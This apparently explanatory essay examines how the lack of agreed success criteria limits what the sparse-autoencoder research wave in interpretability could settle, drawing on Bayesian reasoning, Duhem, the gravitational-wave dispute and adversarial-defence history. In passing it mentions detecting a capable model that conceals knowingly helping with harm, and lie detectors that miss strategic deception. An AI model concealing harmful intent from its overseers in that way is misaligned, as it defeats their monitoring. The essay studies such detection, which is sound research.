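# How missing success criteria limit what waves of alignment research can settle

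## What a research wave is and what it would mean to settle its question

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on the aims their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems do not. The field has few settled methods, and researchers often take up the same one together. A *research wave* is a period in which many groups take up one method or question at once, and interest then falls. Within a year or two, these groups build the same kind of tool, publish comparisons and improve one another's recipes. What a wave can establish depends partly on whether anyone agreed beforehand what success would look like.

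Research waves predate alignment research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes work between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models to see whether they could read off syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. The researchers found many kinds of information in those states, but the survey still treats what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network as an open question. Much earlier, in 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical results on which functions particular neural network architectures can and cannot represent. These results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research that extended well beyond those architectures.

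Interest in a research wave can fall for several reasons, and a graph of papers per year would not distinguish them. The wave may end in a result that its supporters accept. Somebody runs a test that both sides had agreed to respect, the method passes or fails, and people stop because they have their answer. Researchers may also change priorities because they judge that their time would be more useful elsewhere. They may have good reasons and state them openly, but the original question stays open and other groups can keep working on it. Or researchers may drift to newer topics without anyone announcing it. Real endings mix these. For example, a team can change its priorities because of a result that convinces it but not other teams.

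Only an accepted result settles the question, and getting one requires a *success criterion*, which is a finding that supporters and sceptics agree in advance would count for or against the method.

### Activations, probes and steering

The wave with the most extensive recent record concerns sparse autoencoders, a technique from mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations.

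A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. In transformers, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the list after layer twenty is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of the first twenty layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small research models including Pythia-70M, in which each list has 512 entries. Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

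An entry, or neuron, usually does not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space, with the directions nearly at right angles. This works only if few concepts are present at a time, since otherwise they interfere. The explanation also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction and the length of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Neither hypothesis is proven. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition,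 and that some representations are clearly not linear.

If a concept has a direction, researchers can look for it with labelled examples. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. To train one, a researcher collects prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, records the activations, and fits the weights. Probes take little compute to train, but the researcher has to know beforehand which property to look for.

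*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, most simply by adding a multiple of some direction to them. Bricken and colleagues did a version of this with a direction that was active on Arabic script. To check that the direction influenced output as its label implied, they prompted their model with the numbers from one to ten, fixed the direction at its highest observed strength and sampled what the model wrote next.

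### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) should find the directions without labels. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation vector as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. Each unit is a *latent*. In the standard form the encoder computes the strength of every latent, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from those strengths:

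$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token and $F$ is the number of latents, usually several times the length of $x$. The vector $w_i$ and the number $c_i$ are the learned encoder weights and offset for latent $i$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent stays off unless $x$ matches its weights closely enough. The result, $f_i(x)$, is the strength of latent $i$ on this token. The vector $d_i$ is that latent's direction in activation space, with its length fixed at one, $b$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small:

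$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for an average over a large sample of activations. The first term inside the brackets is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the penalty's weight. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

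Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that count does not change when the weights change slightly, so it gives no gradient to train on. They penalise the latents' total strength instead. The length of each $d_i$ is fixed because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every strength smaller and every direction longer. Top-k SAEs, a later variant, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents.

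In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers label the latents after training. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, they usually leave this to a language model. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other text. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the latent's *auto-interpretability score*. A latent with the label "instances of the letter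 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors $g_j$, the concepts that the model really uses, and they hope to learn a dictionary in which every $g_j$ has a close match among the learned directions. Many papers call both the concepts and the learned directions "features". Nobody has a list of the $g_j$ to check against, so it helps to call a learned direction a "latent" to distinguish it from the concept it is supposed to capture.

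### One tool and the ways to test it

Suppose a research group finds an SAE latent, labels it "harmful requests", and claims that it shows whether a chat model recognises a request as harmful. How could others check that claim?

*Ground truth* is the independently known right answer against which researchers could check the tool's output, and the example involves two. The first is whether the request is harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a dataset in which a prompt counts as harmful because of what the user wants. It stays harmful when a jailbreak (a wording designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeds. A request to count the words in a dangerous text is harmless, even if it looks alarming. With care, people can label such prompts. The second is whether the model's activations represent the request's harmfulness as a distinct concept, and whether later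 computation uses it. Researchers have no independently known answer to this for an ordinary language model. They can create a *planted answer* by generating artificial activations from directions they chose, or by training a model to contain something specific and then checking whether the tool finds it.

An *internal metric* is a score computed from the method's own output, with no outside task. Reconstruction error and the auto-interpretability score of the "harmful requests" label are both internal metrics. Templeton and colleagues also used an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the outputs of an experiment. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that activated a latent fitted the latent's description. High ratings for the "harmful requests" latent would mean that it is active mostly on harmful requests, but it could still be inactive on half of them.

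A *downstream task* is one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, in this case sorting incoming requests into harmful and harmless ones. A new method for the task needs a *baseline*, the simpler or standard method that it must beat. In an invented example, a new method with 90% accuracy would lose to a linear probe that reached 99% after a few minutes of training on the same prompts. Another baseline would be to ask a language model directly whether the request is harmful.

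Alignment researchers care about sorting today's prompts mainly as a step toward something they cannot yet measure, such as whether a far more capable model knows that it is helping with harm and conceals it. A *proxy task* is a task measurable today, chosen because progress on it should track progress toward such a goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of priorities that Neel Nanda posted in December 2025, calls the distant goal the North Star. The team suggests testing any proxy by asking whether success on it would actually make you believe you had come closer to the goal. Its example of a bad proxy is a benchmark that a lie detector can pass by catching only explicit admissions while missing strategic deception. The same task can be both downstream and a proxy, because "downstream" describes how the task can be stated and "proxy" describes why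 researchers choose it.

A success criterion for the harmful-request latent might then be that, on jailbreaks absent from the training data, it catches more harmful requests than a linear probe does at the same false-alarm rate. If supporters and sceptics accept this beforehand, the comparison settles which detector is better on that model and those prompts. It does not settle whether the latent matches a concept the model uses. Smith and colleagues separate these two hopes for SAEs, that they will find a canonical set of true concepts and that they will give an imperfect understanding that is good enough to do useful things. People who joined the wave with different hopes will want different criteria.

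### The sparse autoencoder wave, 2023 to 2026

The first SAE results on language models came in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues published in September on two small models and Bricken and colleagues in October on a one-layer transformer. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and public collections of trained SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 appeared the same year. By January 2025 the method's defects were a standard topic, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) gave a list of them in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Early in 2025 Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent. They also pointed to disappointing results in other probing work, in unlearning (removing knowledge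 from a model) and in steering, where the evidence came from the AxBench benchmark. They announced at the same time that their team was giving SAE research lower priority, and in December Google DeepMind presented a broader change of programme. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered what they call a partial rebuttal, in which SAEs come close to AxBench's fine-tuning reference once a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents.

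This record documents the wave's rise better than its decline. One prominent team stepped back from SAE research, explained why, and speculated that the field as a whole had over-invested. Other groups continued, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still discuss SAEs at length as a working tool with known faults.

The wave began with some idea of success. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues named three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can say when each latent is active, people can say what it does to later computation, and the latents together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. They gave no figure for "significant". They also reported looking for a single, easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and finding none satisfactory. Instead they combined manual inspection, statistics on how often latents were active, reconstruction error,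 and toy models with known ground truth. Seven months later Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked a "gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary and used the training loss as a stand-in.

### The claim that waves end by mood

A sceptic might conclude from these admissions that when a field has no agreed success criterion, its research waves end because of changes in mood. On this view, people join out of enthusiasm and leave out of fatigue, and experimental results don't drive either decision. If this is right, interest should fall before new evidence appears or without any, and groups should leave at about the same time even when their results differ and they give different reasons for leaving.

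Fatigue would be a less likely explanation for a withdrawal if the researchers named as their reason specific earlier results that could have gone the other way. Google DeepMind's withdrawal partly fits this description, since the team cut back after SAEs lost a comparison in which it expected they might have an edge. But the account is the team's own and dates from after the decision. Smith and colleagues also say that their probing result alone would not have made them pivot, so the decision rested on accumulated evidence, with no agreed threshold for how much was enough. A return of interest after good new results would also count against fatigue, which gives no reason to expect one. Smith and colleagues did say that they might come back if the method's core problems were resolved.

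Two further findings would weaken the claim. If waves with clear criteria faded in the same way, missing criteria could not be the cause. And if researchers who had seen the same results split according to what they had wanted from the method, disagreement about goals would explain why the wave ended, and mood would explain little of it.

The optimistic counterpart to this claim is the hope that downstream tasks with proper baselines will let waves settle questions that internal metrics could not. That hope fails if the winner of a comparison changes whenever somebody alters the set-up and the two sides cannot agree which set-up was fair. The exchange over AxBench is an obvious place to look for this.

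## The theoretical argument: why results do not settle a question without an agreed criterion

Researchers benefit from agreeing on a success criterion in advance because of how evidence works. A result should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis only as far as it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that a new interpretability method is useful, $U$, and the alternative that it is useless, $N$. For a result $R$, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

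$$\frac{P(U \mid R)}{P(N \mid R)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(R \mid U)}{P(R \mid N)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds, after the result, that the method is useful. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often useful methods produce this result divided by how often useless ones do. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is one and the result should not change anyone's mind.

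Suppose a researcher thinks a method is as likely to be useful as useless, and the method passes an internal metric that useful methods pass 90% of the time and useless ones 80%. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the researcher's confidence that the method is useful rises from 50% to 53%. If the method instead passes a downstream test that useful methods pass 70% of the time and useless ones 10%, the ratio is 7 and confidence rises to 88%. Useful methods fail the downstream test more often than the internal metric, but passing it is much stronger evidence because useless methods rarely pass it. Researchers can estimate how often useless methods pass, for instance by applying a method to a network with random weights.

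The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a method fails the 70/10 test, the probability that it is useful drops to 25%. Many downstream tasks are less informative, because a useful method may not suit the task. If a useful method passes only 30% of the time and a useless one 10%, a single failure lowers the probability to 44%. Five independent failures lower it to 22%, and it takes twelve to get below 5%.

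The two downstream tests differ only in how often a useful method passes, and supporters and sceptics can easily disagree about that number. If both start at even odds that a method is useful and it then fails five tasks, they can reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake in reasoning. A supporter who thinks useful methods pass 30% of the time ends with a 22% probability that this one is useful, while a sceptic who thinks they pass 70% of the time ends with 0.4%.

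Different starting beliefs matter less if people agree on how often useful and useless methods pass a test. Suppose useful methods pass 70% of the time and useless ones 10%. Two independent passes would then raise one person's confidence that a method is useful from 10% to 84%, and another's from 80% to above 99%. So agreeing on a success criterion largely means agreeing on these rates. Researchers need to do this before anyone knows the result, since afterwards a disappointed supporter can always decide that a useful method was never likely to pass.

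### Which assumption failed

Suppose a useful method passes 70% of the time when the set-up is sound, but only 10% of the time, like a useless method, when it is flawed. If the chance of a sound set-up is one in three, the useful method passes 30% of the time overall. The weak test is then equivalent to the strong test with a two-in-three chance that the set-up is flawed.

There are several reasons to doubt the "harmful requests" latent. The language model that labelled it may have described it badly, or the chat model may not represent harmfulness as a single concept. If an LLM judge grades the outputs, it may grade them wrongly. The SAE may also have learned from the wrong kind of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, where researchers identified a "refusal" latent from chat-formatted text and it failed to generalise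 to ordinary web text.

Doubt of this sort limits what repeated failures can show. The fall to 22% assumed five independent tests, each with its own chance of a faulty set-up. If all five use the same SAE, and the only doubt is whether that SAE is sound, five failures leave the researcher's confidence at about 40%. Further failures barely lower it, because a supporter can attribute them all to the shared fault. The researcher would learn more by checking the SAE. Once the researcher knows it is sound, a single failure lowers confidence to 25%.

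The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem for physics early in the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that a physicist can never test one hypothesis by itself. The prediction follows from the hypothesis together with other theories that the physicist takes for granted, including the theories behind the instruments. If the predicted effect does not appear, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is wrong, but not which.

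One of his examples concerns polarised light. Neumann had assumed that the light's vibration is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that this would produce alternating dark and light bands in a particular arrangement of beams. He looked for the bands, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with the experiment if intensity depends on the average potential energy instead.

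In Duhem's account, what he calls good sense ends disputes that logic leaves open. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that readers have wrongly taken Duhem to mean that adjustments elsewhere can always save a hypothesis. Biot, for example, kept adding corrections to defend Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Biot gave up, although logic did not force him to. Duhem adds that good sense is vague, that people do not all come to it at the same time, and that vanity delays it.

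The history of optics therefore counts against the strict claim that results settle nothing unless people have agreed on a criterion. Foucault's measurement was so persuasive because the wave theory and the projectile theory made opposite predictions, which made the result much more likely under one theory than the other. But the hypotheses that SAEs are useful and that they are useless seldom make opposite predictions about any single task.

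### When the instrument is in doubt

Duhem's physicists could rely on most of their apparatus, but the sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute in which scientists disagreed about whether the apparatus worked. He called the problem the *experimenters' regress*. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of teaching slides by Feiten, quotes the central passages of Collins's book *Changing Order*. Physicists must build a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. They can know that the detector is good only by seeing it give the correct outcome, which depends on whether the waves are there.

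The dispute concerned Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who used large aluminium bars as detectors and in 1969 claimed about seven signals a day, far more than cosmological theory allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his critics found fault with five. Physicists told Collins that when they weighed the experiments, they considered factors such as the experimenter's reputation, his nationality and the prestige of his university. Collins inferred that no scientific criterion could establish whose findings were valid. Feiten objects that this does not follow, because scientists may use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

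Some of Weber's critics tried to end the regress by calibrating the detectors. They sent electrostatic pulses of known strength into their own bars and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. In a note on the chapter, Collins argues that this need not have ended the regress, since Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse mimics a gravitational wave.

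Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks the physicists had good reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002), he points out that the critics had exchanged data and analysis programs, and that they found nothing even when they applied Weber's preferred algorithm to their own data. Weber could not detect the calibration pulses, and had admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences between his detectors. Franklin concedes that the physicists applied no formal rules but calls their judgement reasonable. He adds in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the episode is not at all typical of experiments in physics.

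Collins and Franklin are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Collins denies arguing that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin's list of checks is hard to dismiss, and it explains why most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by 1975. But calibration could weaken Weber's case on his own terms only because he had accepted the pulses as a fair test, and Nautilus reports that he never accepted the critics' overall verdict. So a community can reach a reasonable judgement without a rule agreed in advance, but this may take years, and the method's main supporter may never accept the judgement.

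The regress affects whether latents match the concepts a model really uses, because a good SAE is one that finds those concepts and there is no separate list to check it against. People can still test whether a latent sorts harmful requests correctly, since they can label the requests without an SAE. Planting known answers serves the same purpose as Weber's calibration pulses, and a critic can question it in the same way, by asking whether an artificial concept resembles a natural one.

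### Earlier warnings about interpretability

Machine-learning researchers had raised the problem for interpretability well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what papers meant when they called a model interpretable. The papers' reasons for wanting interpretability included trust, the discovery of causes, reliability under changed conditions, help for human decision-makers and fairness. Papers also differed on what makes a model interpretable. For some, a person had to be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. For others, each part had to have an intuitive meaning, or a separate technique had to be able to produce an explanation afterwards.

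Many papers asserted that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, but whether that is true depends on the definition of interpretability, and most papers gave none. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to work through than a compact network, and that its inputs may be heavily engineered quantities with no plain meaning. He suspected that such claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He asked anyone claiming interpretability to fix a specific definition, and anyone offering after-the-fact explanations to state an objective and show evidence that the explanations meet it. If researchers have posed the problem badly, he wrote, "neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient to address the underlying problem".

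Lipton also warned that researchers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. In likelihood-ratio terms, a convincing explanation is weak evidence for a method if a useless method can also produce one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do a real task with the method's help, as when doctors make diagnoses. The baseline is how much human-written explanations help them. In *human-grounded* evaluation, ordinary participants do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or using an explanation to predict the model's output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and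 uses a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the formal level was most appropriate after human experiments had validated the proxy, but they also allowed it for immature methods. SAE research fits the second case better. Its training loss rewards sparsity, and researchers adopted that loss before anyone had shown that sparser dictionaries help people do anything. The auto-interpretability score resembles the human-grounded prediction task, except that a language model replaces the person and predicts a latent's activity instead of the output of the model being explained.

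The paper also contains an objection to demanding clear criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every way a complex system might be unsafe. If people could write down a complete criterion, they could test for it directly and would have less use for interpretability. Interpretability researchers may therefore be unable to provide a complete criterion, since their work is needed mainly when nobody has one.

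But the objection is compatible with partial criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves suggest asking whether an explanation helps people find more errors, and people can count errors without a complete theory of safety. They also observe that formal definitions of fairness and privacy allowed rigorous research on both subjects to flourish.

### What researchers have answered since

Progress was slow at first. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) still found little literature on evaluation metrics, despite an abundance of methods.

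The complaint was still current in 2026, when Orgad, Barez and colleagues argued in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria and that new methods are not the bottleneck. They contrasted the field with mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks. They proposed judging interpretability work by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made, though they exempted exploratory work from having to show this immediately.

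Their paper also records improvements. The AxBench benchmark compares interpretability-based steering methods against prompting and fine-tuning. Another benchmark, MIB, gives researchers a common way to compare methods for locating the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, which they previously lacked. These benchmarks provide the stated objective Lipton asked for, at least for the tasks they cover. They leave open which proxies are best for which real-world applications, the first open question on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list.

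Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that many current ones fall short. One of their reasons is close to Duhem's. Several different features can appear to influence the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to tell which, if any, is the real cause. The agreement between the two 2026 papers is weaker evidence than it looks, since Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez helped write both.

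### A field with a shared test

Research on adversarial examples shows what a criterion can do. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier get it wrong, although a person would see no difference. Many groups proposed defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as "teeming with defense methods".

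The defences came with explicit claims. A typical paper limited how much the attacker could alter an image, for example by no more than 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and stated what the attacker knew. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence except any random choices the defence makes while running. The claim was that the classifier would stay accurate against such an attacker.

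In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the defences in the nine papers accepted at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They adapted their attacks to each defence and kept to the limits set in its paper. Seven of the nine defences relied on an effect that hampers standard attacks without making the classifier robust. Six of those seven failed completely, four with 0% accuracy on attacked images and the others with 5% and 9%. The seventh failed partly, keeping 55% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues attribute to imperfections that made the best attack fail in practice. The original papers proposed combining three of the seven defences with a further training technique, but these figures are for the defences alone.

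The defenders had few grounds to dispute the result. If the classifier mislabels an altered image within the limit, that image is a counterexample, whatever tool produced it. A defender could still suspect that the defence had been rebuilt incorrectly, so Athalye and colleagues released their code for others to check.

Shared limits alone had not been enough. The original papers had used the same limits and reported robustness because their attacks were too weak to expose the flaw. Good and bad defences alike survive a weak attack, so surviving one is about as little evidence as passing the internal metric in the example above. Athalye and colleagues also note that one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. One of the two defences that did not rely on the effect, a method that trains the classifier on adversarial examples,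 kept 47% accuracy. The attacks by Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate the original claims about it, though a later attack might.

The criterion captured only part of what people cared about. Users want a classifier that makes only the mistakes a person would make, but the limit covers just one kind of small change. Athalye and colleagues say that it is often easy to break a defence with imperceptible alterations that fall outside its stated limits. They also note that training on one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others. A defence could therefore meet the criterion without giving users the dependable classifier they wanted.

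Failing the narrow test, however, does show that a defence falls short of the wider goal. A classifier that breaks under one kind of tiny change is not dependable, so the test could rule defences out even though it could not show that any of them was good enough. Most downstream tests of SAEs cannot rule them out in this way. A latent that loses to a linear probe at detecting harmful requests might still help researchers discover something they had not thought to look for, so the result gives a supporter who hoped for such discoveries little reason to abandon SAEs. It does count against SAEs for someone who wanted them specifically to improve the detection of harmful requests.

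## Internal metrics: what reconstruction and label scores can show

SAE research had no equivalent of an attack that produces a counterexample. Researchers mostly ranked new SAE variants by four scores, which need only the SAE, the language model and ordinary text.

The first is *explained variance*, which measures how closely the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ matches the original $x$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

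Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that returned $\bar{x}$ for every token would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The second is the average number of active latents per token, written $L_0$. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, then $L_0$ is the sum of all the $p_i$. Researchers usually aim for an $L_0$ between 20 and 200. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison sets explained variance against $L_0$. Even an SAE that does well on both can be uninformative. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that an infinitely large SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct perfectly and still give no insight. It would be a lookup table with one entry for every possible activation.

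*Loss recovered* measures what the reconstruction does to the language model's predictions. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs, and measure how badly the model then predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, loss recovered is 95%, even though the 0.4 rise in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The score is high partly because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

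The fourth is the auto-interpretability score. Cunningham and colleagues computed it as a correlation, but later work often uses a classification test instead. A language model is given the latent's label and new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share it classifies correctly, so random guessing scores about 50% if the passages are evenly split.

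### A variant that improves on every score

An invented example shows how all four scores can improve while the SAE gets worse for a particular user. Suppose a chat model receives 100 requests, of which 60 are harmless, 20 ask for help with hacking and 20 ask about explosives. The model represents harmfulness as a unit vector $h$ and explosives as a perpendicular unit vector $e$. Its activation is zero on a harmless request, $h$ on a hacking request and $h + e$ on an explosives request.

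SAE A has one latent for $h$ and one for $e$, so both are active on explosives requests. SAE B also has a latent for $h$, but its second latent points along $h + e$ and can reconstruct an explosives request alone. The encoder keeps the first latent off on these requests by giving it a negative weight on $e$. If the sparsity penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.2$, the lowest loss for either SAE makes each active latent 0.1 weaker than perfect reconstruction requires. On every explosives request, this weakening affects two latents in SAE A but only one in SAE B.

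| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Average active latents | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Training loss | 0.114 | 0.093 |
| Harmful requests on which the first latent is active | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Loss recovered would normally rise too, because SAE B's reconstruction of an explosives request lies closer to the original along the same line. The label score would probably not fall. A language model given the hacking requests that activate the first latent might still label it "harmful requests", and the random passages in the test would rarely include a request about explosives, so the test would not expose the mistake. But a user who used this latent as a detector would miss half the harmful requests. Here the user could add the second latent, but in a dictionary of 65,000 latents they would first have to find out which other latents fire on part of the concept.

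This happens in real SAEs, where researchers call it *feature absorption*. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that might be active on 95% of those words but miss the rest because other latents represent them instead.

### What an average over latents hides

Researchers usually report the label score as a plain average over a random sample of latents. Smith and colleagues argue that this is misleading because a latent active on every third token counts the same as one active once in a million. They imagine an SAE with $M$ latents for an activation vector of $N$ entries. All but $N$ of the latents are easy to label because each responds to one specific pair of adjacent tokens. The other $N$ latents reconstruct the rest of the activation and have no clear meaning.

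Take 73,728 latents and 2,304 entries, realistic sizes for the open model Gemma 2 2B. If the pair latents score 1 and the others 0, the plain average is 0.97. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score $s_i$ by its frequency:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If the 2,304 obscure latents are active on every token, and at most one pair latent is active alongside them, the weighted score is below 0.001. The average number of active latents would also reveal this extreme case. But suppose an SAE has 65,000 latents, with 100 active per token, and 20 obscure latents are always among them. Those 20 barely change the plain average score, although they make up a fifth of the latents active on each token.

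The team tried both averages on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The plain average showed no clear pattern. The weighted average fell in nearly all the SAEs as more latents were active per token. The exceptions were versions of the JumpReLU SAE, in which a latent stays off until its input passes a learned threshold. Their weighted scores rose again when many latents were active. At every level of sparsity, frequent latents had worse labels than rare ones.

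One of those versions used a modified training penalty, which removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. The frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret, or training may have split each of them into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret.

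### Language models with random weights

Weighting corrects the average but does not show whether a good label reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025; ICLR 2026).

The control was used earlier in image classification, where a saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Heap and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) as the precedent for comparing a method's output on a trained network with its output on a randomised one. If a map looks the same for both networks, it cannot be showing what the classifier learned, however convincing it seems.

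Heap and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which they replaced every weight with random noise, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, except that they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and the corresponding output weights;
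- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They trained top-k SAEs with 32 active latents per token on 100 million tokens, and repeated some of the runs with a billion. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each one and test it. In the main test, the model saw passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. Random guessing gives 0.5 on their measure.

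On the largest model, label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control's scores stayed near 0.5. The randomised models' explained variance was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. On the one-billion-parameter model, a very small SAE with only four active latents per token had label scores similar to the standard SAE's, even though its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse.

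On smaller models such as Pythia-70M, however, the randomised versions had relatively low label scores, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as models grew. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Loss recovered could not be used to compare the two, because a randomised model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes little difference.

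Heap and colleagues also found that the trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, because most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. One latent in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers" in text about gaming, simulators and shoes. In the trained model, some latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

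It is less strange than it sounds that a random network gives labelled latents. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of vectors, $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, in which few of the $a_j$ are above zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

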